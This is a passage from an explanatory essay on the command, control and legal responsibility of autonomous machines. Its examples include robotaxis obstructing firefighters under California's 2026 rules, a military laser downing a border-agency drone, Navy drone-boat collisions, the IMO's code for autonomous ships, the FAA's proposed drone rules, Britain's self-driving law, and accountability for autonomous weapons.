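Both sides agree that firefighters and police officers shouldn't routinely move robotaxis. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told the hearing that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance", as Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports. A Waymo spokesperson replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move the cars and that the company wants to limit its use. Crews need this ability when nobody answers, but the company can come to rely on it, because its own staff don't have to collect the cars that firefighters move.

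The problem extends beyond San Francisco. In July 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its letter describes cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

### The California rules

California has tried to give emergency officials some authority over the cars without bringing the companies into the incident command. The requirements in *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a regulation of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, took effect on 1 July 2026. They apply to driverless vehicles lighter than 10,001 pounds, which includes robotaxis but not heavy trucks.

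| Situation | What the company must provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An official telephones | Remote staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | How soon the car must move |
| An official stands beside the car | A voice link reaches such staff within 30 seconds | What happens if the network is down |
| An official wants the car moved | Staff can immobilise it, make it move as directed, or let the official move it | Which of these comes first |
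| An official closes an area | The company orders its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | How soon the area must be empty |

The two-minute limit applies to the company's order to its cars, not to the cars' departure. For the fire near Grant Avenue, Waymo would have had to send its order by 5:34 pm and answer the telephone within 30 seconds of the call at 5:43. It could have met both deadlines without the car moving. An order to leave doesn't help if the car is stuck, so the crew may still need someone at the scene who can drive it.

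California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states the duty more strongly, requiring any car already inside the closed area to leave and barring others from entering. A company whose cars violate this may have its permit restricted or suspended, depending on the circumstances. The regulation itself sets no deadline for the last car to leave, perhaps because no company could guarantee meeting one in a traffic jam. During drafting, commenters objected that the department's definition of a closed area required more than state law did. California DMV then aligned the definition with the law's wording, which also refers to an order to "leave or avoid" the area.

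Remote assistants, the staff who answer these calls, must now follow first responders' instructions and be able to immobilise a car, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). During a call, a firefighter can therefore instruct another organisation's employee. But the assistant may receive conflicting instructions, for example if a police officer wants the car left in place as evidence and a fire captain wants it moved. The officials then have to settle the conflict between themselves, which is easier under a unified command.

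Companies must also report each time a car gets stuck and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely, and must state whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes and then moves off by itself doesn't count, so some obstructions that matter to a fire crew will go unreported.

The rules are too new for anyone to know how well they work in a large emergency. Many of the calls will come during the same events that overload the remote staff, so a company could answer every call in time and still have nobody free to deal with the cars. KQED reports that a bill in the US Congress would create a similar national system, with response plans, a 24-hour hotline and emergency area closures.

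### A laser in Texas

Robotaxi companies know that they should obey a fire captain, but when two government agencies operate in the same place under separate commands, neither may have a duty to obey the other. In late February 2026, the US military judged a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles from El Paso, to be a threat and shot it down with a laser. The drone belonged to CBP, the US border agency. Funk and Toropin (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, date the shot to 26 February, while Reuters (2026) gives 25 February.

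US officials confirmed to The War Zone that the drone was small and that the weapon was a LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment (*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). In a joint statement with CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the military called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was "within military airspace" (Quesada, 2026, *Pentagon Used Laser to Mistakenly Take Down CBP Drone*). Congressional aides said that drug cartels often fly drones over the area, according to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global. The laser crew therefore had some reason to expect a hostile drone.

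The FAA, which manages the airspace, responded by closing more of it. According to Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the military must formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace. CBP had fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss about two weeks earlier, without hitting anything. The military and CBP were therefore both using lasers against drones in the same region, and at least one of them was also flying drones there.

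The public record doesn't show who misidentified the drone, whether CBP had told the military about the flight, or whether anyone tried to check before firing. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Defense, Homeland Security and Transportation departments to investigate jointly. Each of the three organisations belongs to a different department, so their nearest common superior is the president. In the Black Hawk shootdown, the two services had a common commander in the region.

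By April, the FAA and the Pentagon said they had assessed the laser's safety and established proper protocols, and that it did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026) also cites unnamed people who said the military had not coordinated properly with the FAA. The safety assessment covers the danger to airliners but not how a laser crew can recognise another agency's drone.

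### Navy drone boats with several suppliers

Control can also be split under a single organisation if it buys the parts of a robot from different companies. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. In one, off the California coast in July, a boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it from the side, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive (2025) reports that in a video of the collision, the moving boat approaches at high speed and appears to carry on afterwards.

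Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention.

A single unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Jeans that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon has since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Jeans doesn't establish that this software caused either accident, and L3Harris says it stands behind its product.

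The account still helps show how such an arrangement could lead to an accident. The table is a general illustration of how control of a towed boat might be divided, not a finding about the Navy's tests.

| Who | Part of control | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boat maker | Onboard system that turns commands into thrust and steering | Why the autonomy software wants more speed |
| Autonomy supplier | Software that chooses course and speed | That a crew has attached a tow line |
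| Support crew | The tow line and the towing boat | Whether the towed boat still accepts commands |
| Test director | When the test starts and stops | Which mode each supplier's software is in |

Suppose the autonomy software still has a destination stored when the crew attaches the tow line. The software detects that the boat is moving too slowly and commands more thrust. The onboard system executes the command because it is valid and comes from an authorised source, and the boat accelerates into the people towing it. Each supplier's product has worked as specified, but neither specification covered being under tow, perhaps because each supplier expected the other, or the Navy, to deal with it.

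A chain of command that runs only through people would not prevent this. Everyone in the support boat may know who the test director is, but the captain still needs a way to cut the engine's power himself before he attaches the line. A director who sees one boat stall needs a single command that stops every boat nearby, regardless of manufacturer.

### Comparing the remedies

Organisations can reduce these problems in several ways, which cost different amounts and work at different speeds.

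| Remedy | What it solves | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander, or a unified command | Conflicts between the organisations' goals | Time to set up, and some independence for each organisation | The commander's order can't reach the machine |
| Liaison officer | Nobody knows whom to ask in the other organisation | A trained person on every shift | The liaison has no authority to get anything done |
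| Agreed zones | Machines meet where nobody can coordinate them in time | Lost work or service inside the zone | A machine is already inside, or the zone is out of date |
| Shared display | People don't know whose machine is where | Equipment, attention and the release of sensitive data | A machine is missing from the display, or nobody has the right to act on what it shows |
| Common software interface | Orders take too long to pass between people or systems | Agreement between suppliers, testing and security | Both sides understand the message but attach different meanings to it |

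A unified command suits the warehouse fire, where the police and the fire service can stand together and decide what the drone should do. It would be an expensive answer on the Texas border, because the military and CBP patrol there every day for different purposes, and putting one under the other would change much more than their use of drones. A liaison officer from each agency in the other's operations room would be cheaper. The laser crew could ask whether the drone is friendly before firing. But if the answer takes a minute and the drone flies at 15 metres per second (an invented speed), it travels

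15 m/s × 60 s = 900 m

in the meantime, which may be too far if it carries explosives. A shared display would give the answer sooner, provided that CBP enters every flight and is willing to tell the military where its drones are. The crew must also know that a drone missing from the display isn't necessarily hostile.

When zones are agreed in advance, nobody has to answer a call at the critical moment. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that the city arranged to keep robotaxis out of part of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm on three days of the October 2026 event. Companies can adjust their software beforehand, so the cars should never reach the crowds. The drawback for passengers is that robotaxis can't take them into the area, while ordinary taxis can. Such a zone suits a festival with a published timetable but not a fire,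 because nobody knows in advance where a fire will be.

The common interface looks most useful for emergencies at short notice, because it can carry an area closure to every company at once. It also saves work as the number of organisations grows. In an invented example, 20 cities that each connect separately to six robotaxi companies need 120 connections. With a shared format, each city and each company builds one, for a total of 26. California gives companies 30 business days after a request to provide the information officials need to start sending closure messages, so a city that waits until the next power cut to ask will be too late.

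An interface standard such as NATO's for drone control specifies how to send a speed command, but it won't by itself prevent an accident if one supplier takes "stop" to mean "hold this position", which can require thrust, and another takes it to mean "cut the engine". The suppliers can discover such differences by testing their products together, including with a boat under tow or a link that fails halfway through a command. Buying from several suppliers makes the Navy less dependent on any single one, but it has the disadvantage of creating more combinations to test.

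Organisations need the same kind of rehearsal. SFMTA wants regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies and test the plans in joint exercises. It notes that companies have cooperated best with local agencies while a decision on their permits was pending. Regulators could therefore require an exercise before they allow a larger fleet, which would take up some of the companies' time and staff. The warehouse's owner could run a smaller exercise by inviting the fire service in one evening and asking its officer to get forty robots out of the aisles with only a radio and the vendor's telephone number.

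## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose robot 17 breaks a firefighter's leg on the night of the fire. She wants her medical bills paid, some of her colleagues want somebody punished, and the fire service wants to prevent another injury. The owner, the vendor, the vendor's supervisor and the night manager can each blame one of the others, and an inquiry could go wrong by blaming nobody or the wrong person.

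### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

People normally blame someone for an injury only if that person could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. Suppose robot 17 has learned to pass close to low, stationary objects because they have always been pallets. A firefighter kneeling over a hose produces similar sensor readings, and the robot hits her. No engineer wrote this behaviour into the software, and the supervisor could not have predicted it.

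The gap is smaller than it looks, because someone decided to let the robot keep learning after delivery and to test it only among pallets. That person may be to blame for the earlier choice, like the drunk driver in Flemisch and colleagues' example. But even careful testing would not have predicted some injuries. For those, the law can make a manufacturer or an insurer pay the medical bills without proof of fault, though this doesn't identify anyone to blame.

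The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, is that so many people contribute to what an organisation does that each person's share seems too small to answer for. In the Black Hawk shootdown, for example, 130 factors contributed, and the only court martial ended in acquittal.

An invented calculation shows how this can happen even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose three independent safeguards protect the firefighter, and each fails in one emergency out of 100. All three then fail together in one out of

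100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

Three managers, unaware of one another, each save money on a different safeguard, so that each safeguard fails one time in 10 instead of one in 100. All three now fail together in one emergency out of 1,000. Each manager can correctly say that his saving alone would have raised the risk only to one in 100,000, but together the three savings made the accident a thousand times as likely.

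In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the nearest operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over a technical system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the control room light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its position. The operators thought the valve had closed, misunderstood what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned a fault into a serious accident, but also criticised their training, the control room and the regulator.

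Naming one responsible person in advance helps with the problem of many hands, because that person answers for the whole operation. But it can also turn them into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Making a company responsible gives the operator some protection, but a person still has to take the controls when a robot heads for a firefighter.

### One master for a ship without a crew

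Maritime law has long made one person, the master, responsible for a ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has kept this role for ships steered by software alone or by people in a *remote operations centre* ashore. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships but not warships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) specifies cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

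The Code is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a binding version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032.

| Question | What the Code recommends |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the ship? | A human master, at all times and in every mode of operation |
| Where is the master? | On board or at a remote operations centre, but on board if anyone else is |
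| Can the master change during a voyage? | Yes, but only one master is responsible at any given time |
| When can a new master take over? | After having enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and get to know the ship and the centre |
| From where can people control the ship? | From one location at a time, clearly indicated both in the centre and on board |
| How can people override the navigation system? | By a simple means that works immediately and is independent of the system |
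| What records must exist? | A complete record of operations, including automated decisions, stored for at least 30 days |

The Code thus has separate rules for command and control, requiring one master to command the ship and one location from which it is controlled. Its conditions for a transfer also cover what the pilot near Nogales skipped. The two control stations must be able to synchronise all necessary information, and the ship must not go out of control during the switch.

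On an autonomous ship, the software may draft a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change one until the master has checked and approved it. The master should also receive alerts at all times and be able to take control in an emergency. If the ship runs aground on its planned route, investigators can at least identify who approved the plan.

The two rules can put command and control in different places. Suppose two technicians are repairing a pump at sea while an operator ashore steers the ship. Because the technicians are on board, the master should be there too, and he answers for the ship even though he isn't steering it. He needs a way to intervene, but the override rule covers only places from which someone can control navigation. The shipowner must therefore fit controls on board or accept that the master can intervene only by asking the centre over the radio.

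The Code also allows only one master per ship at a time, but its manning rules don't limit how many ships one master may have. They require a separate manning document for each ship and, for a centre with several ships, a joint plan approved by every government concerned. If a centre approved for one ship adds another, its approval may need a review. These requirements give governments a chance to refuse an unrealistic arrangement, but they will have to decide for themselves how many ships to allow.

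### The capability gap

A rule that names a master doesn't ensure that the master can do the job. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this risk a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to carry it out. The vendor's supervisor was in a similar position when he was responsible for thirty-eight robots he couldn't see.

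Time is often the scarcest of these. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute. If the remote master is dealing with another vessel and needs three minutes to understand an alarm, the ship travels

370 m × 3 ≈ 1.1 km

before he can make an informed decision. These figures are invented, but a quicker override button would not shorten the three minutes.

International law requires masters to help people in danger at sea when they reasonably can, which is harder for a master ashore. He can turn the ship towards a sinking yacht, but he can't lower a ladder unless the designers have made that possible. The Code therefore calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship and for equipment that works without a crew. Neves da Luz points out that appointing a master does not satisfy the duty if the ship cannot carry out the rescue.

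Some of the Code's provisions are meant to prevent a capability gap. Remote operators should not be given any duty they cannot perform safely from the centre, and they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control. But under the Code, crew and operators should also always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Nobody can be certain of that, especially at night with more than one alarm sounding. After an accident, a lawyer could cite this requirement as proof either that the operator should have coped or that the company ran a ship it could not supervise.

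Working from an advanced draft of the code, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between requiring human oversight and calling a ship autonomous. The adopted definition softens the contradiction, because it covers systems that determine their actions without human intervention only "under specified conditions". A person can supervise such a system without taking part in each decision. Friedman's concern still matters in practice. A ship that needs a human ready at every moment saves less labour than its owner may have hoped, which gives the owner a reason to assign that human several ships.

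The Code doesn't settle civil or criminal liability, so a court may find someone other than the master liable. Under the Code, investigators should be able to trace software to the organisations that developed, deployed or operated it, and the company should document how it divides tasks with the centre. These provisions could help a court assess the roles of people and organisations other than the master.

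The IMO plans a trial period to gather experience before it writes the binding version. Neves da Luz wants the trial to include transfers between centres, weak connections, attempts to override the system under time pressure, and alerts from several ships at once. He argues that the IMO may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from uneventful voyages. Shipowners may be reluctant to report such incidents, though, if a report could later count against their own masters.

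### A company in place of a pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed moving responsibility for many drones from the pilot to the company. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) sets out the proposed rules, known as Part 108, for low-altitude flights in which nobody directing the drone can see it with their own eyes. The rules would allow uses such as package delivery and surveying, but not carrying people (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025).

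Under the existing rules, known as Part 107, all the responsibility fell on the individual, even one flying for a company, according to DroneLife. Under the proposal, the operator would usually be the company itself. For riskier operations, such as those with large fleets, the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two required positions:

- The *operations supervisor* is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of this person as the "final authority". The supervisor also has to ensure that staff are properly trained.
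- The *flight coordinator* oversees flights and gives the drones high-level commands through automated systems, without steering them directly.

The proposal doesn't require either of them to hold a pilot's certificate, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. It would also limit the number of drones per flight coordinator. An inspector could easily check this limit, but a fixed number doesn't account for many drones needing help at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

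Many companies and industry groups objected to the loss of manual control. They argued that the design removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground operations that rely on skilled pilots, according to a later note on the public comments (DLA Piper, 2025). The objection is strong for a single drone near a power line, where a pilot may spot a problem that the software misses. It is much weaker when one pilot oversees twenty drones, because the pilot can steer only one at a time.

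Removing the coordinator's steering controls could also make blame fairer, because nobody could reasonably accuse her of failing to steer. The operations supervisor has more influence over the causes of an accident, such as poor training, although her employer may still control the budget. If the company gives the supervisor the title but no power to delay flights, she will be blamed instead for accidents she had little power to prevent.

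The rule is not yet final, so its details may still change. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, and the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation and, on some journeys, a person in the vehicle.

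| Duty-holder | Who this is | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | Whether the vehicle still drives itself safely and legally |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | A company that runs journeys on which nobody aboard has to be ready to drive | Detecting problems during the journey and dealing with them |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is in a position to take the controls | Matters such as insurance and roadworthiness, and driving after the vehicle has properly asked them to take over |

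While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the company answers to the authorities. The immunity can end once the vehicle has requested that the person take over and allowed enough time, so the design of that request determines when responsibility shifts. A driver woken by an alarm on a bend may become responsible before she is able to take control.

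Compensation is handled separately, under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to trace the fault in the software. The 2024 Act also provides for the company to nominate an individual, who can be prosecuted alongside it if the company gives false or misleading safety information. The individual is responsible only for that information, which an honest manager can control, and not for every crash.

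The British approach therefore makes organisations responsible for the driving and individuals responsible for narrower duties. It would fit the warehouse quite well. The vendor would answer for how the robots behave and how many of them one supervisor has to watch, and the supervisor would answer for his response to the alarms he can see. But most of the Act still needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government did not expect it to be fully working until the second half of 2027, so no difficult accident has yet tested its duties.

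### Weapons and the limits of a commander's guilt

In 2019, the states party to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another is that these systems should operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles aren't a treaty, and they don't specify what a commander must know or be able to stop.

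Negotiators have since been working on elements of a possible agreement and must report to the convention's 2026 review conference. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that the others accept. Until they agree on something binding, a commander's personal guilt depends mainly on criminal law written for human subordinates.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control. This applies only if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. If a soldier murders a prisoner, a court can apply these tests to the soldier's captain. If a drone kills the prisoner, the drone has committed no crime, because it has no intent. The captain can then be liable under this rule only if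 a subordinate who programmed or launched the drone committed a crime.

Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with committing the crime directly, and they would have a strong case if she sent the drone to kill civilians. A case based on recklessness would be harder, because the Rome Statute normally requires a person to intend the result or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing about a risk is usually not enough.

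The five-drone swarm that attacked civilian trucks 0.86 per cent of the time shows the difficulty. A commander who sends it past one such truck takes a small risk. If it assesses 1,000 civilian trucks over a campaign and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.98%

She then knows almost for certain that the swarm will attack civilians by mistake, but not which ones. Whether this counts as knowing that the crime will happen is debatable, and a defence lawyer would argue that she approved each mission separately.

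Distance can help a commander's defence. In 2018, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had killed and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. One of the majority's reasons was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. The commander of a robot swarm that is out of radio contact could argue that she was able to do even less.

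A state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever machine they use. It can be required to compensate another state, although a victim's family may never receive any of the money. Individuals can be held criminally liable, but criminal liability was never meant to cover every wrongful death in war. An army that wants commanders to answer for careless use of autonomous weapons needs its own disciplinary rules about testing, limits and approval, so that breaking them is an offence even if nobody can prove intent.

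### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

A sceptic could object that naming the people responsible mainly benefits their employers. A shipping company could put one master ashore in charge of five ships and dismiss him when one runs aground. The chain of command would look clear, but the people who decided to give him five ships would never appear before an inquiry.

The sceptic fears cases like the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car maker's emergency braking to switch off during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

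The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to brake. Vasquez had some control and neglected a real duty. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine that almost always works, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Britain's new immunity would not have protected someone in her position, because it covers authorised vehicles, not test cars with safety drivers.

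An experiment suggests that the public would divide the blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people invented stories in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would.

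The result matters for anyone whose job is to supervise a machine, though it comes from people reading short stories rather than jurors who have heard weeks of evidence. A supervisor is responsible for catching the machine's mistakes, so every mistake she misses also counts as hers. Accidents in which only the machine has erred will therefore be rare, and the machine's designers will often receive less blame.

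The best reply to the sceptic is that a named person's duties must match her ability and authority. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) includes this among four properties that turn the much-debated idea in its title into requirements for designers. Checking the vendor's supervisor's role against these requirements can show, before an accident, that the supervisor would be blamed for it without having the ability or authority to prevent it.

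| Property | The supervisor on the night of the fire |
|---|---|
| People have specified the conditions, including moral limits, in which the system may operate, and it stays within them | Missing, if nobody decided whether the robots may keep moving in smoke |
| People and machines have suitable and compatible models of each other and of the situation | Missing, because he sees icons on a map and the robots don't recognise a hose as a sign of people |
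| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Missing for the thirty-eight robots whose cameras he can't see |
| The machine's actions are linked to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility | Partly present, because the log leads to his account, but he may not know that he answers for routes the software chose |

The four properties have no score, so two assessors could disagree about whether a match is good enough. They also don't fully resolve the sceptic's objection, because the employer writes the job description and can claim that the duties match, and an employee who needs the wages may sign it. The named person therefore needs a right to refuse. A master who doesn't yet understand the situation should be able to decline command without losing his job, and the previous master, or the company if there is none, should stay responsible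 until the new master accepts.

If a person's duties are limited to what she can manage, her organisation should answer for the rest, because it controls the staffing and equipment. Holding a named person responsible works best for decisions that someone has to make within minutes, while holding a named organisation responsible works best for decisions it made months earlier. A law that holds only one of them responsible will probably overlook part of what caused the outcome.

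### Records that show who was in command

Neither design helps much if investigators can't establish who had control of the robot at the moment of the accident. The last command it received isn't enough to establish this.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Who had command, and who had control? | Each transfer, with both names, the time, the acceptance and any unfinished task |
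| Which person was using the account? | Logins, shift rosters and the device used |
| What did people order? | Every order and stop, including rejected ones, with its sender and time |
| What did the software decide by itself? | Its mode, version, sensor data and chosen action |
| What could the operator know? | The screen contents, alarms and quality of the connection |
| Could the operator have acted in time? | The number of robots assigned, other open requests, hours on shift and training |
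| Who had changed the rules? | Changes to permissions, thresholds and speed limits, with the name of whoever approved them |
| What did people tell each other? | Radio and telephone recordings |

All these records need a common clock. In the earlier example, the supervisor gained control of robot 17 at second 7. If his console's clock were three seconds slow, its log would show the change at second 4, when the night manager still had control. An investigator could then conclude that the software had given two people control of the robot at once.

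For ships, the IMO's code requires logs detailed enough to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions, and governments and marine investigators can ask for them. The remote operations centre should also keep its data in tamper-proof storage. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), a joint submission by IACS and three governments, included draft wording on logging, both on board and ashore, when a ship enters a degraded or fallback state. Keeping separate copies in the two places would help if the ship sinks or if someone ashore alters a file.

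A 30-day minimum for keeping data may be enough after a collision, because everyone knows at once that they have to save it, but it is too short for finding a pattern. The log that showed 16 console freezes before the Predator crash near Nogales went back nearly four months, if not more, and a system that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of the older freezes. Keeping every camera image for years would be expensive and intrusive, but a list of transfers, overrides and faults takes up little space, so companies could keep it much longer.

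If nobody gives a necessary order, the log has no entry for it, so an investigator can detect the omission only by comparing the alarm times with the record of who was in charge. When several organisations are involved, each may hold part of that record, and the vendor may withhold its part as a business secret. The owner should therefore secure access to the full record by contract before any accident occurs.

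Detailed logs can also make the supervisor more likely to become a scapegoat. They may record his every click to a tenth of a second but not his managers' decision to give him forty robots. The vendor should also keep a record of that decision, including the reasons for it, any warnings from staff and who approved it.
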